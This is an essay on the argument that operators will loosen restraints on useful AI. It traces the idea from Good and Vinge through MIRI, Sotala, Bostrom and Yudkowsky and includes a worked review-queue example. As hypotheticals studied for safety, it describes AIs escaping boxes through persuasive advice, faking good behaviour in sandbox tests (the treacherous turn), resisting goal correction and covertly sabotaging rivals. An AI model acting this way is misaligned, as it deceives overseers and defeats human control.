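# The argument that operators will inevitably loosen restraints on useful AI systems

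## What does the argument claim, and what must be true for it to work?

In AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, the loosening argument is the claim that people who run a useful but restrained AI will sooner or later relax its restraints. They may do so because a competitor has a freer system, because an army fears losing to one, or because the restraint is slow and expensive. The early AI safety writers who made the argument had in mind hypothetical machines far more intelligent than people. They concluded that confinement is temporary at best, so lasting safety has to come from the AI's goals. They were arguing against the view that a dangerous AI is no threat as long as somebody keeps it locked up.

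The argument is mostly about people and institutions, and it doesn't require the AI to be malicious or clever enough to escape its restraints. But it does depend on several assumptions about usefulness, competition and law, any one of which could be false even if the others are true.

### Boxes, oracles, tools and agents

A restraint is any limit on what an AI can do or reach, such as isolation from the internet, a requirement that a person approve each action, a filter on its output, rules about use, or release to only a few customers. The operator is whoever decides how much the AI may do, which might be the developer, a company that buys access, an armed force or one person at a laptop. A single system often has several operators. A customer can switch off an approval step that the developer shipped with the model, so one operator may loosen a restraint that another left in place.

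The strictest restraint in the literature is boxing, or confinement, in which the operator cuts the AI off from networks and the physical world and leaves it a narrow channel for communication. Boxing suits an oracle AI, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, describe as an AI that does nothing in the world except answer questions. They find that even this limited design is hard to control.

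The distinction between tool and agent comes from Karnofsky (2012), in the critique reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described each as a short set of instructions. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, who decides what to do, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, but the driver can ignore it. He also distinguished tools from oracles, complaining that safety writers pictured an oracle as an agent with drives of its own that people had trapped in a box. A tool has no drives, so it doesn't need to be trapped.

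Karnofsky presented the separation of the two steps as a safety feature, because a programmer can always write the harmless second step. But the separation also makes the harmful second step easy to add, since whoever owns a good tool already has the difficult part of an agent. A commenter under the repost made the same point, that a tool AI can become an agent AI with relatively little work.

The alternative to these restraints is to make the AI safe by giving it goals that people would be glad to see it achieve. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the two approaches capability control (limiting what an AI can do) and motivation selection (shaping what it wants). The goals-not-restraints doctrine holds that only motivation selection can last. Its proponents developed this view from 2001 under the name "Friendly AI".

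### Release and escape

The loosening argument assumes that boxing an AI works, but claims that people will open the box anyway. The better-known worry about boxing is that a sufficiently clever AI would break out, either through a security flaw or by persuading a guard to let it out.

Writers often give both reasons together. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky was criticising) lists three grounds for doubting that boxing will work in the long run. One is that a superintelligence would be far more persuasive than any guard could anticipate, which is a worry about escape. The other two concern release. An AI with internet access would be better at whatever its creators built it to do, so they would be strongly tempted to grant that access. Other laboratories would also build their own superintelligences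 "weeks or decades" later, and nobody could hope to contain them all.

Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, separates the two routes to autonomy more carefully and adds a third, in which the AI stays in its box but ends up in control because everyone follows its advice. He lists several motives for voluntary release. The first, economic gain or competitive pressure, is the one the loosening argument relies on most. Someone might also free an AI on moral grounds, having come to see it almost as a child, or because they were confident it was harmless. Sotala also includes desperation, citing the economist James Miller's argument that a person close to death, or on the losing side of a war, could rationally gamble on a dangerous AI if survival mattered more to them than anything else. In a later post, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*,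 Sotala adds criminal and terrorist purposes.

Escape and release need different remedies. Better security engineering helps prevent escape, but it does nothing to stop an owner from releasing the system. Changing the owner's incentives or taking the decision out of the owner's hands helps prevent release. Release also becomes a danger at a lower level of ability than escape, because an AI has to be very capable to outwit its guards, while an owner will release a quite limited system if it is profitable, and such systems are.

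One case is on the border between escape and voluntary release. Suppose an AI behaves impeccably for two years because that is the quickest way out, and its operators then choose to release it for reasons it supplied. Sotala's scheme counts social manipulation as escape, which seems right for deliberate deception. From the outside, though, this case would look exactly like operators rewarding a good record.

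### The four premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A restraint makes an AI less useful to its operator than the same AI would be without it.
2. Operators who restrain their AI less gain from doing so, and their gain puts pressure on those who restrain more.
3. Operators under this pressure give way. They relax the restraint instead of bearing its cost.
4. Nothing outside the competition, such as a law or an agreement between rivals, stops them, and one release may be enough to do serious harm.

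Therefore restraints are at best temporary, and safety must lie in the AI's goals.

**Usefulness.** Premise 1 is that restraints reduce an AI's value. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* offers what it calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except report its results, which makes it as good as a tool, and it can do better by acting where that would help. So the agent should match or beat the tool everywhere, provided, Gwern adds, that it has had enough data to learn when acting is a bad idea. An AI that sometimes deletes a customer's database is worth less to that customer with full access than without it, so the restraint is part of what the customer is paying for. Premise 1 also doesn't specify how much value a restraint removes. A restraint that reduces an AI's value by 2% and one that reduces it by 60% both satisfy the premise, but they would put very different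 pressure on operators to loosen them.

**Pressure.** Sotala gives the example of a company that puts AI in charge of more and more of its business because competitors doing the same would otherwise outcompete it. The page *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It*, says that AI laboratories are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Premise 2 also requires that the operator benefits before it is harmed, or that the harm falls on someone else. Sotala cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 through a software glitch, as a sign that some companies will accept such risks if the profit is large enough. But Knight Capital bore that loss itself. Sotala allows for this, and expects large established companies to hold back while startups, with less to lose, go first.

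Gwern lists things that might slow or stop the adoption of agents, including regulation and the fear of rare disasters, then remarks that "the pressure will always be there". That may well be true, but we can infer little from constant pressure about how often people yield to it. For operators to inevitably loosen restraints, every means of resisting the pressure must eventually fail. Gwern makes a more modest forecast, that people will systematically prefer agents to tools unless the agents are considerably worse. That could be true even if many operators held out for a long time.

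**Nothing outside stops operators from loosening restraints, and one release is enough.** The second half of premise 4 means the argument needs a much weaker claim than "inevitably". If a single free AI could do irreparable harm, careful behavior by most operators is not enough to prevent it. Sotala gives the example of a cautious group that contains its AI perfectly, but this does limited good because another group later builds an AI and deliberately sets it free. For illustration, if 100 operators each have an independent 99% chance of keeping their restraints in place, the chance that all of them do so is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%.

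Both assumptions in that calculation are open to doubt. Operators watch each other, and one law can bind all of them, so their choices are not independent. They may all keep their restraints or all loosen them. One release is enough only if the AI could then do something irreparable and nobody could stop it. This is almost true by definition for the superintelligence that MIRI had in mind, but it is false for a customer-service program with too much access to the billing system. For that kind of system, the argument has to rely on widespread loosening.

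The step from the premises to the conclusion also has a gap, which Karnofsky identified. When people told him that someone would surely build an agent to outrace other teams, he answered that a programmer who unleashes an agent for the sake of power is already ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and would be unlikely to use a theory of Friendliness, which would slow the project down as much as any other precaution. He thought the right response was security measures that prevent such people from launching unsafe agents. Work on an AI's goals also carries a safety tax (the performance, speed or money given up for safety), so competition should push developers to cut back on it, just as it pushes them to loosen restraints.

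Karnofsky's objection seems to me to hold where the same party builds the AI and uses it to race against competitors. It is weaker where someone else loosens the restraints. A customer who deletes an approval step does not retrain the model, so whatever goals a careful developer managed to instil remain.

### Four kinds of loosening

Restraints can weaken in at least four ways. The word "release" suggests only one of them, in which someone lets the system out at a single moment.

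- **Full release.** The operator removes the restraint altogether, by connecting a boxed AI to the internet, for instance, or by turning an oracle into an agent that acts unsupervised.
- **Step-by-step widening.** The operator grants a little more access at a time, each step small and often sensible. Karnofsky recommended a version of this: let a tool AI collect data with less and less human review, once it is clear that the steps work as intended. Sotala's "gradual takeover" scenario is the pessimistic version, in which companies and governments hand over one function after another until too much depends on the AIs for anyone to take the functions back.
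- **Approval as a formality.** The rule stays and the checking stops. Sotala gives a list of what a person nominally in charge might lack, including the time, the motivation and the confidence to verify the AI's advice. Following the advice is also a good way to avoid blame. He describes robots that detect snipers and point them out to soldiers: if the soldiers always fire where the robot points, giving the robot a gun would only "dispense with the formality" of a human trigger finger.
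- **Replacement by a freer rival.** Nobody loosens anything. The restrained AI keeps all its restraints and loses its users to a system that has fewer.

Replacement is easy to miss when looking only at individual operators' decisions. A survey could find that every company had kept its safeguards, even though most of the work had moved to companies that had few to begin with. A similar process underlies the idea of gradual disempowerment, which comes from a paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (abstract quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*). They argue that people could lose influence without any sudden betrayal, chiefly because machines become the more competitive choice in almost every role.

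### A worked example: the review queue

Suppose a software company lets an AI propose changes to its code, but a person must approve each one. The AI proposes 1,000 changes a day. The company's 20 reviewers can each properly check 20 a day, so they clear 400 and the other 600 wait. After a five-day week, 3,000 changes are in the queue, and the company is getting 40% of what the AI could give it.

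A manager goes through the changes, decides that half of them are "low-risk", such as corrections to the documentation, and waives review for those 500. The reviewers now receive 500 a day and still clear 400, so 100 wait. By any measure she can see, the waiver has worked well, and the obvious next step is to find another 100 changes a day that could count as low-risk. If a better version of the AI then proposes 1,500 a day in the same proportions, 750 need review and 350 wait, so she looks for exemptions again.

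Gwern explains the pattern with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times faster. If the human check takes half of a trading system's time, for example, speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed. In the code example, the ceiling is 400 approved changes a day however good the AI gets, so the reviewers appear to hold back more output each time the AI improves.

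The waiver is an example of step-by-step widening. The manager could instead have told the reviewers to clear the whole queue. Each would then have had to review 50 changes in an eight-hour day, which cuts the time per change from 24 minutes to under 10. The rule would still have applied, but approval would have been becoming a formality. Or she could have changed nothing, while a competitor with no review step shipped 1,000 changes a day to her 400.

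None of this forces her to exempt changes from review. With 50 reviewers she could check everything, and after the first waiver she needs only five more than she has. Whether she hires them depends on what a reviewer costs, what a change earns, and who bears the harm when a bad one gets through. She will have less and less evidence about that harm. If one in every 1,000 low-risk changes contains a serious fault, then among the 500 that nobody reads each day, one gets through every two days on average. The company finds out only when something breaks, which may be months later, and until then the waiver appears harmless. If a regulator or a large customer insists on a named reviewer for every change, however, the manager cannot grant exemptions and must either hire reviewers or accept the queue.

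## Who made the argument, and how did it develop?

The loosening argument developed in stages. In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that competition would defeat safety rules built into a machine's mind, but his argument against confining a machine in a box did not depend on competition. Later writers applied the competition argument to boxes and to systems that only give advice. They also gave reasons operators might release a system even without competitors, such as a long record without accidents.

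### Good and Drexler: machines that stay under control

The idea that a superhuman machine needs the right goals is older than the argument that restraints on it will fail. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, predicted in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could design a better one, and so on in an "explosion". He thought this could lead to Utopia or to human extinction, depending on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, dates the call for human-friendly goals to Good's report.

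Good's better-known statement comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Good wrote that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The proviso is a little circular, because people can learn from the machine how to manage it only if it is already manageable. It also assumes that people who had learned to control the machine would keep doing so, which proponents of the loosening argument deny. Good did supply one motive for haste, though. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and anyone who believes that will find a slow, cautious project hard to defend. Gizmodo observes that people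 who quote Good almost always leave out both the opening claim and the proviso about docility. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for example, ends its quotation just before "provided".

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed restraining superhuman machines. In Vinge's summary, Drexler agreed that such machines were coming soon and threatened the human status quo, but thought people could surround them with rules or physical confinement, examine their output, and use the results safely. Unlike Good's machine, Drexler's wouldn't need to be docile, but his approach would require a barrier that holds, people able to check the output, and owners who continue to want both safeguards.

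### Vinge's two arguments

Vinge, who also taught mathematics and computing at San Diego State University, responded to Drexler in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. Vinge (1993) called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and discussed its physical and mental forms separately.

Vinge argued that physical confinement would fail because a machine could think much faster than its guards. He compared the machine to a person shut in a house with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he thought, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about 32 seconds of the guards' time. Vinge called a machine that is faster than a person but no wiser "weak superhumanity",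 and he expected a qualitatively better mind to be stranger still.

Vinge's argument assumes that the guards leave the machine running at full speed and act on its advice. It doesn't depend on rivals, profit or war. Whoever owns the hardware could slow the machine down, pause it or ignore its advice, but that would make it much less useful. The loosening argument relies on this as the reason owners won't do so, a premise Vinge left unstated at this point.

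The other form of confinement is to build rules into the machine's mind, as in Isaac Asimov's stories about robots that must not harm people. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a device "clearly inferior to the unfettered versions", and that human competition would then favor the development of the more dangerous models.

The sentence in which Vinge came closest to the loosening argument in 1993 was about rules built into a machine, not about confining it. A built-in rule is closer to a goal than to a locked door, so if competition works against strict internal rules, it may well work against carefully chosen goals too. Vinge also describes replacement rather than loosening in the narrow sense, since the machine with rules keeps them and loses to a rival that somebody else built without them.

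He used competition again to argue that prohibition would fail. Even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, he wrote, progress would continue, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. Laws or customs against building such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first. He thus asserted the premise that nothing outside the competition will stop it, but gave no example of a ban that had failed.

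Vinge did not estimate how much ability a machine would lose under safe rules, and his essay suggests that the loss might not always matter. He called the Asimov dream a wonderful one and imagined a willing slave a thousand times as capable as its owner, able to grant every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. An owner with that machine might not miss the extra power of an unfettered one. The loss would matter if the owner had to beat someone else's unfettered machine in a market or a war. The competition argument therefore requires rivals in direct contest, not just someone somewhere with a freer system.

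### Two versions of Vinge's text

NASA published the symposium version of the paper, and the magazine *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly changed version in its Winter 1993 issue. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), evidently the magazine's text, changes the passage on confinement in ways that affect the argument.

| | NASA version | Evidently the *Whole Earth Review* version |
|---|---|---|
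| Drexler's proposal | rules or physical confinement | confinement |
| How the boxed mind gets free | "helpful advice" that incidentally frees it | "a way to escape" |
| Which rules cost ability | "performance rules strict enough to be safe" | "any rules strict enough to be effective" |
| Asimov's willing slave | included | omitted |

The change from "safe" to "effective" makes the claim broader. The NASA wording allows for rules that do some good but fall short of safety, and that only slightly reduce the machine's ability. Competition need not remove those rules. The magazine wording leaves less room for them, since any rule that works at all makes the machine clearly inferior. Vinge may have just been tightening his prose for a general audience. But the weaker NASA claim is easier to believe, because many products have some safety features and sell well.

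The change about escape goes the other way. In the NASA version, the masters unknowingly free the prisoner by following its advice, which is closer to the later worry about advice that its recipients never question. A prisoner who finds "a way to escape" might need no help.

The essay also appeared in *The Transhumanist Reader* as *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), with comments that Vinge added in 2003. In them he distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes decades or more and leaves time for planning and experiment, from a hard takeoff, in which the change to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours. The most nightmarish hard takeoff he could think of was an arms race between two nations, each with its own secret project, ending with all human control and judgment surrendered to very destructive goals. Vinge had mentioned military advantage only in passing in 1993, but in the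 2003 comments he made a military race his worst case. He also made the danger depend on the speed of the change, since he thought foresight might help in a soft takeoff.

### The MIRI FAQ: temptation without a rival

Luke Muehlhauser wrote the FAQ for MIRI in or after 2011, judging by the events it mentions. His answer on boxing gives three reasons to doubt that it would work: the temptation to grant internet access, the AI's powers of persuasion, and the number of other projects that would follow.

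The first of these applied the usefulness argument, which Vinge had made about built-in rules, to the box. Its version doesn't depend on competition. A government with a monopoly on the technology would be tempted to loosen the restraints, and so would a charity trying to cure a disease. That makes the argument more general than Vinge's but also weaker, because an operator without rivals can wait without losing the benefits to someone else.

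The point about other projects depends on how quickly they follow. Muehlhauser gives a range of weeks to decades between the first superintelligence and the second. A few weeks would be too short to add to the safeguards already in place. Over decades, governments could write laws, inspect laboratories and perhaps use the first machine to help control the others.

Elsewhere in the FAQ, competition has the opposite effect. Muehlhauser warned that economic and military pressure might lead designers to rely on "other methods" of controlling AIs with undesirable motives, until, as the AIs grew more sophisticated, they took one risk too many. The hurried designer in this passage relies on restraints because giving the machine good motives takes longer. The two claims are compatible if the designer adopts a cheap restraint at the start and loosens it later, when it begins to cost money. But they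 show that competition alone does not settle whether a developer will use more restraints or fewer. It favors whatever is cheapest at the time, which may be confinement when a system is new and poorly understood.

### Sotala and Yampolskiy: where speed matters

Kaj Sotala, then at MIRI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gave the argument its fullest early statement in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey that a physics journal published on 19 December 2014. They reviewed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks. They concluded that, in general, external constraints might gain time with less advanced systems but would be useless against truly superintelligent ones. They added that a free-acting AGI could serve its creators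 better, which "reduces the probability" that everyone would adopt constraints, a much more cautious claim than inevitability.

The section on oracles, headed "Oracles are likely to be released", makes a stronger claim. Its main example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that slower investors also gain from being faster than their competitors, and that a trading program improves with more sources of knowledge. They therefore expected financial firms to adopt most advances towards general AI quickly, with little chance for a person to vet the decisions. They concluded that oracles were unlikely to stay pure oracles for long.

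Trading is good evidence that speed pushes people out of decisions, but weaker evidence that operators release systems they had restrained. Sotala and Yampolskiy don't describe a firm that kept a program in an advisory role, came under pressure, and then let it trade. The programs they have in mind were built to trade.

Their military example fits better because a specific restraint changes. Citing the ethicist Wendell Wallach, they reported that the US military was seeking to move from a person in the loop, who must order a robot to use lethal force, to a person on the loop, who supervises and can intervene. Human Rights Watch had already described defenses against incoming missiles and rockets that give the operator only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala and Yampolskiy called these systems automatic, since they run pre-programmed sequences in structured settings,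 but a person with a few seconds and no other information can do little more than accept the plan.

From the two examples, they drew the general rule that autonomous systems are likely to dominate any broad domain that combines high stakes, an adversary and a need to act quickly. Someone whose opponents are handing control to AI "might have little choice" but to do the same. They list warfare, fraud detection and corporate management among such domains. The rule gives no reason to expect people to lose control of decisions in a planning office or a museum archive, where there is no opponent and no deadline measured in milliseconds.

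Two other motives in the section don't involve competition between firms or armies. Some designers might free an AGI because they prefer, for moral or aesthetic reasons, that advanced minds have more freedom. The other motive is desperation, as in Miller's case of the desperate owner, described earlier. Suppose a dying man owns a confined AI and has a 1% chance of surviving the year. He thinks a freed AI would save him with probability 10% and otherwise kill everyone. If he cares only about his own life, it is rational for him to free it, since 10% is better than 1%, but this cuts everyone else's chance of survival from nearly 100% to 10%. A rule that one person can't release the AI alone would prevent this. A government losing a war could make the same calculation, and it would be harder to stop because it makes the rules.

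Sotala and Yampolskiy also considered bans, discussing the writer Bill McKibben's examples of societies that gave up a technology, such as China's retreat from seafaring in the 1400s and Japan's from firearms in the 1600s. They replied that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War, and they found no precedent for permanently giving up a general, multi-use technology. But a temporary restraint can still be very valuable. By their dates, more than two centuries passed between Japan's retreat from firearms and its part in the Second World War, and a pause that long would greatly improve the prospects for making AI safe.

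### Advice that nobody dares overrule

In trading and war, people are pushed out of the loop mostly by lack of time. In their next section, Sotala and Yampolskiy described how people can lose control of decisions even when they have plenty of time. Their example is APACHE, an expert system that gives doctors medical advice. They cited an earlier warning that, as trust in APACHE grew, it might become common practice to act on its recommendations automatically. Challenging the system would then become harder, until in effect it dictated clinical decisions.

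The mechanism depends on how institutions assign blame. If a patient dies, a doctor who followed the system has followed accepted practice, but one who overruled it must explain herself. Even if a doctor believes the system is wrong in a particular case and thinks she is 60% likely to be right, she may still do as it recommends if the hospital would punish her for her own mistake but not for the system's. This can happen without anyone giving the system new powers or changing the rule that the doctor decides.

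Sotala and Yampolskiy gave two reasons why an oracle might give bad advice, which would make deferring to it risky. It could bias its answers towards getting more computing power, because it would answer better with more. Or, if its goal were to answer as many questions as possible, it might manipulate people into asking easy ones. They concluded that oracles could be a useful stepping stone, and safer than free-acting AGIs for as long as people kept them as pure oracles. But they thought oracles could not solve the problem alone, because turning an oracle into an agent is relatively easy and many people would have reason to do it.

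### Bostrom: a good record as the reason to relax

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, after Sotala and Yampolskiy had written their survey. Chapter 8 contains a story in which operators let a dangerous AI out because the evidence seems to be in its favor.

In the story, AI systems spread over years into cars, trains, household robots and military vehicles. In early accidents, a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the AIs' poor judgment, and some people call for tighter rules while others call for smarter machines. The smarter machines have fewer accidents, so people come to believe that greater intelligence makes an AI safer. Then a team tests a far more capable AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment for experiments, and finds that it is cooperative and becomes more so as it gets smarter. Objectors now face a history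 of false alarms, a favorable safety trend, a successful test and large industries that depend on the technology, and the team goes ahead.

Bostrom argued that an AI with hostile goals would also pass. If it is intelligent enough, it will see that behaving well while it is weak is the best way to gain its freedom, and it will wait until it is strong to act on its real goals. He called this the treacherous turn.

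The team learns little from the sandbox test about whether an AI is hostile and patient. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that it is. A hostile, patient AI passes every time, while a well-meaning one passes 90% of the time because it sometimes blunders. After a pass, the chance that the AI is hostile is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90), or about 11%, so the team should be very slightly more worried. The test is still good at finding clumsy or openly dangerous systems, and where those are the concern, a record of good behavior is a sound reason to extend trust.

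In Bostrom's story, the operators think the danger has passed, whereas Vinge's competitors accept a danger to gain an advantage and Miller's dying owner accepts one to save his life. Laws that punish recklessness would not stop Bostrom's team, which is not reckless by ordinary standards, and a regulator who saw the same test results might well approve the release. But the story relies heavily on the AI being able to hide its goals throughout testing. If researchers could inspect those goals directly, or if deceptive systems tended to slip up while still weak, the team might discover the deception in time. The story also applies less to ordinary software, where a long run without accidents is usually good evidence of safety.

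### Sotala's list of 2018

By February 2018 the motives were scattered across several texts, and Sotala collected them in the post on catastrophic AI risk discussed earlier. His summary table divides one of the five motives, confidence that the AI is safe, into two kinds. Operators may think the AI lacks the ability to do harm, or they may trust its values. The team in Bostrom's scenario makes the second mistake. The first is probably more common, since an operator can make it about any new system whose abilities nobody has fully measured.

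Sotala wanted the discussion to stop relying on a single story in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over, because critics could fairly object that such a story depends on many specific details. He offered a set of alternatives, any one of which could end badly, so disproving one would not disprove the others. He also argued that release could be dangerous at a lower level of ability, since an AI that was unimpressive in most respects could still be a threat if it was good enough at cyberwarfare, biological warfare or manipulating people.

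The most distinctive item is the AI that is "confined but effectively in control". Officially it only advises a corporation, but its advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. In an accompanying scenario, Google's strategic advisor AI guides the company's product launches, and Google grows more powerful by following its advice. The AI nudges Google into increasingly questionable actions that society is too weak to stop. Hard-to-understand code written by the AI quietly sabotages other companies' AI projects. Google becomes the dominant world power, although nobody decided to let the AI out.

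This case combines APACHE's authority over doctors with the unblemished record in Bostrom's scenario. It is hard to test for, because a board that always follows excellent advice would make the same decisions whether it was exercising good judgment or had stopped exercising any. One sign of judgment would be that someone at the company still had the time and standing to work out their own answer before seeing the AI's.

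Sotala compiled the longest list of reasons for release but did not claim that release was certain. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the chapter that the post summarises, Sotala (2019) concludes that each scenario needs its own assessment of plausibility and its own safeguards. Sotala also appears to have replied under the post that regulation might help if many corporations came to run their daily business on early forms of AGI, though the details would be difficult to get right.

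| Author | Year | Pressure named | Restraint thought to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | None, though he thought survival required building the machine early | None, if the machine is docile |
| Drexler | 1986 | None | None; he expected confinement to work |
| Vinge | 1993 | The machine's speed of thought | Physical confinement |
| Vinge | 1993 | Economic, military and artistic competition | Built-in rules; legal bans |
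| MIRI (Muehlhauser) | 2011 or later | Temptation of a more useful AI; persuasion; many projects | Boxing |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy | 2014 | Speed and rivalry; desperation; moral or aesthetic views | Oracle designs; human approval of each action |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy | 2014 | Trust in the system; fear of blame | Human judgment over advice |
| Bostrom | 2014 | A good safety record; industries with money at stake | Sandbox testing before release |
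| Sotala | 2018 | Profit, crime, ethics, confidence, desperation; fear for one's job | Confinement; advice-only roles |

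## How much did the case for safety through goals rest on it?

The case for safety through goals rather than restraints began with the claims that a superintelligent AI would get past any barrier and that an AI with good goals wouldn't want to. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) made both claims at book length. Its case doesn't depend on whether operators ever loosen restraints on purpose. The loosening argument became useful because it covers situations that those two claims don't.

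### Conservative in the engineer's sense

Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit people and don't harm them, by any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. This includes AIs that have only just reached that point and AIs far beyond it. He therefore ruled out any method that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since such a method might work very well at first but would "fail utterly in the long term". In the same passage he called it "conservative" to assume that nobody can forcibly constrain an AI.

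Yudkowsky put "conservative" in quotation marks because he meant it in an engineer's sense. An engineer designing a toll bridge is being conservative if they assume ten times as many drivers as expected, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks, whereas someone forecasting the bridge's revenue is being conservative if they assume half as many. A conservative futurist, like the forecaster, would assume that an AI improves itself slowly, depends on human cooperation, and can be unplugged if the first version goes wrong. Yudkowsky wanted designers, like the engineer, to assume that the AI becomes superintelligent within weeks or hours, has its own nanotechnology, and gives them no second chance.

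So the claim that restraints fail entered the doctrine partly as a safety margin, much as an engineer might design a bridge to hold tanks without predicting that tanks will cross it. Yudkowsky believed that an extremely fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, but he argued that the margin was worth having even if a slower one was more likely. By his rough arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of an AI with power over billions of lives should count as much as the certainty of a traffic-control AI with power over a few million.

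The risk that operators will loosen an AI's restraints is a good reason to design its goals as if nothing else will protect anyone, but not to leave out the restraints, just as engineers still fit brakes that may fail. It also doesn't show how long an actual restraint would last.

### Charging an open door

Yudkowsky's second claim was that restraints guard against the wrong danger. In *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), an essay that appeared six weeks before the book's formal launch, he argued that people who picture a safe AI as a mass of safeguards and coercions are imagining a hostile nature that strains against them. Human hostility took millions of years of evolution to produce, he argued, and nothing like it would appear in source code by itself. Restraints built to hold it back would therefore meet no resistance.

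In the book he called this outlook the adversarial attitude. He objected that people with this attitude pile up safeguards against events that could happen only long after the AI had started to go wrong. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote.

Yudkowsky also thought that arbitrary rules wouldn't last in an AI able to rewrite itself. If programmers patched its goals without a reason that it could come to accept, the patch would survive only until the AI was mature enough to notice it. The ability to rewrite itself would do no harm in an AI with good goals. Gandhi could have chosen to be evil, he pointed out, but Gandhi's own philosophy made that change undesirable.

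This part of the case depends on an AI being able to change its own goals. If it can't, an arbitrary rule may last as long as the developer wants, and the important question becomes what the developer wants.

The essay also illustrates bad goals with an AI whose absolute goal is to paint cars green. If the factory decides to switch to red, the AI will resist, because it predicts that it would paint fewer cars green after being altered. Yudkowsky's remedy was to have the AI treat its goals as guesses about what it ought to want, and the programmers' corrections as evidence. An AI built this way would welcome a correction, so nobody would have to force one on it.

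### Safeguards that the AI accepts

Yudkowsky still saw a place for safeguards. He thought that developers could have them only with the AI's consent, and that a Friendly AI would give it. He reasoned that a young AI would recognize that an untested machine like itself might malfunction. It would then want precautions against its own future failure, even ones that hampered it slightly, if they hampered a malfunctioning AI much more.

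One of his examples was a "poor man's flight recorder", which writes a readable copy of the AI's thoughts to storage that the AI can't alter. Any intention to hide something would be recorded before the AI could hide it. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the AI's goals have a 5% chance of going wrong. If they go wrong, the recorder prevents a disaster 50 times as large as the value of a good AI's work, and if they don't, it reduces that value by 1%. The expected loss is 0.95% of the value of the work and the expected benefit is 250%, so a well-meaning AI should want the recorder.

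The AI's owner may calculate differently, because the 0.95% comes out of the owner's revenue while most of the disaster would fall on other people. If the owner expects to bear a thousandth of the damage, the recorder is worth only 0.25% to the owner, who would do better to switch it off. An owner who expects to die in the disaster would reconsider. The AI's consent doesn't bind the owner, so the loosening argument applies to this safeguard just as it does to a box. A Friendly AI could protest or refuse to work without the recorder, but that would help only if the owner had no other AI that would do so.

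### The case that both claims miss

Two arguments against boxing don't cover an AI that is clever enough to be very useful but not clever enough to break out of its box, and whose goals nobody has been able to check. The first is that a superintelligence defeats barriers, but this AI isn't superintelligent. The second is that a good AI has no wish to escape, but nobody knows whether this one is good. A defender of boxing can reasonably propose to keep it in the box and use its answers.

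To answer that proposal, a supporter of safety through goals needs a reason to think the box won't stay shut. The loosening argument supplies one, since even a box the system can't escape protects people only while every operator keeps it closed. If somebody copies the program and runs it elsewhere, the copy keeps any good goals the program had but is no longer in the box.

The organiser of an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* noticed the same gap. In *Superintelligence 13*, a summary of the first half of chapter 9, the organiser remarked that boxing and similar methods seem only to delay a superintelligence, because sooner or later someone will be less careful and an unconstrained AI will overtake the controlled one. On this view, restraint is much like slowing down AI research, in that it helps while people look for a better solution but isn't a solution itself.

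The organiser then doubted this, for two reasons. A controlled AI might be almost as useful as a free one, so there would be little pressure to free it. A controlled AI might also help people reach a more stable situation before anyone careless caught up. A political scientist who joined the discussion was less hopeful, complaining that participants kept writing "we" as though there were only one side. Even within one country, he said, several security agencies compete for funding and prestige, and some will be less careful than others without meaning to evade the controls.

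### How Bostrom ranked the two approaches

Chapter 9 of *Superintelligence* begins with two agency problems. The first is a sponsor's ordinary difficulty in getting employees to do what the sponsor wants, and the second is a developer's difficulty in getting the AI to do what the developer wants. Bostrom offers two families of answers to the second problem, capability control and motivation selection. The loosening argument is closer to the first problem, because it's about a person with power over the AI who acts against everyone else's interests.

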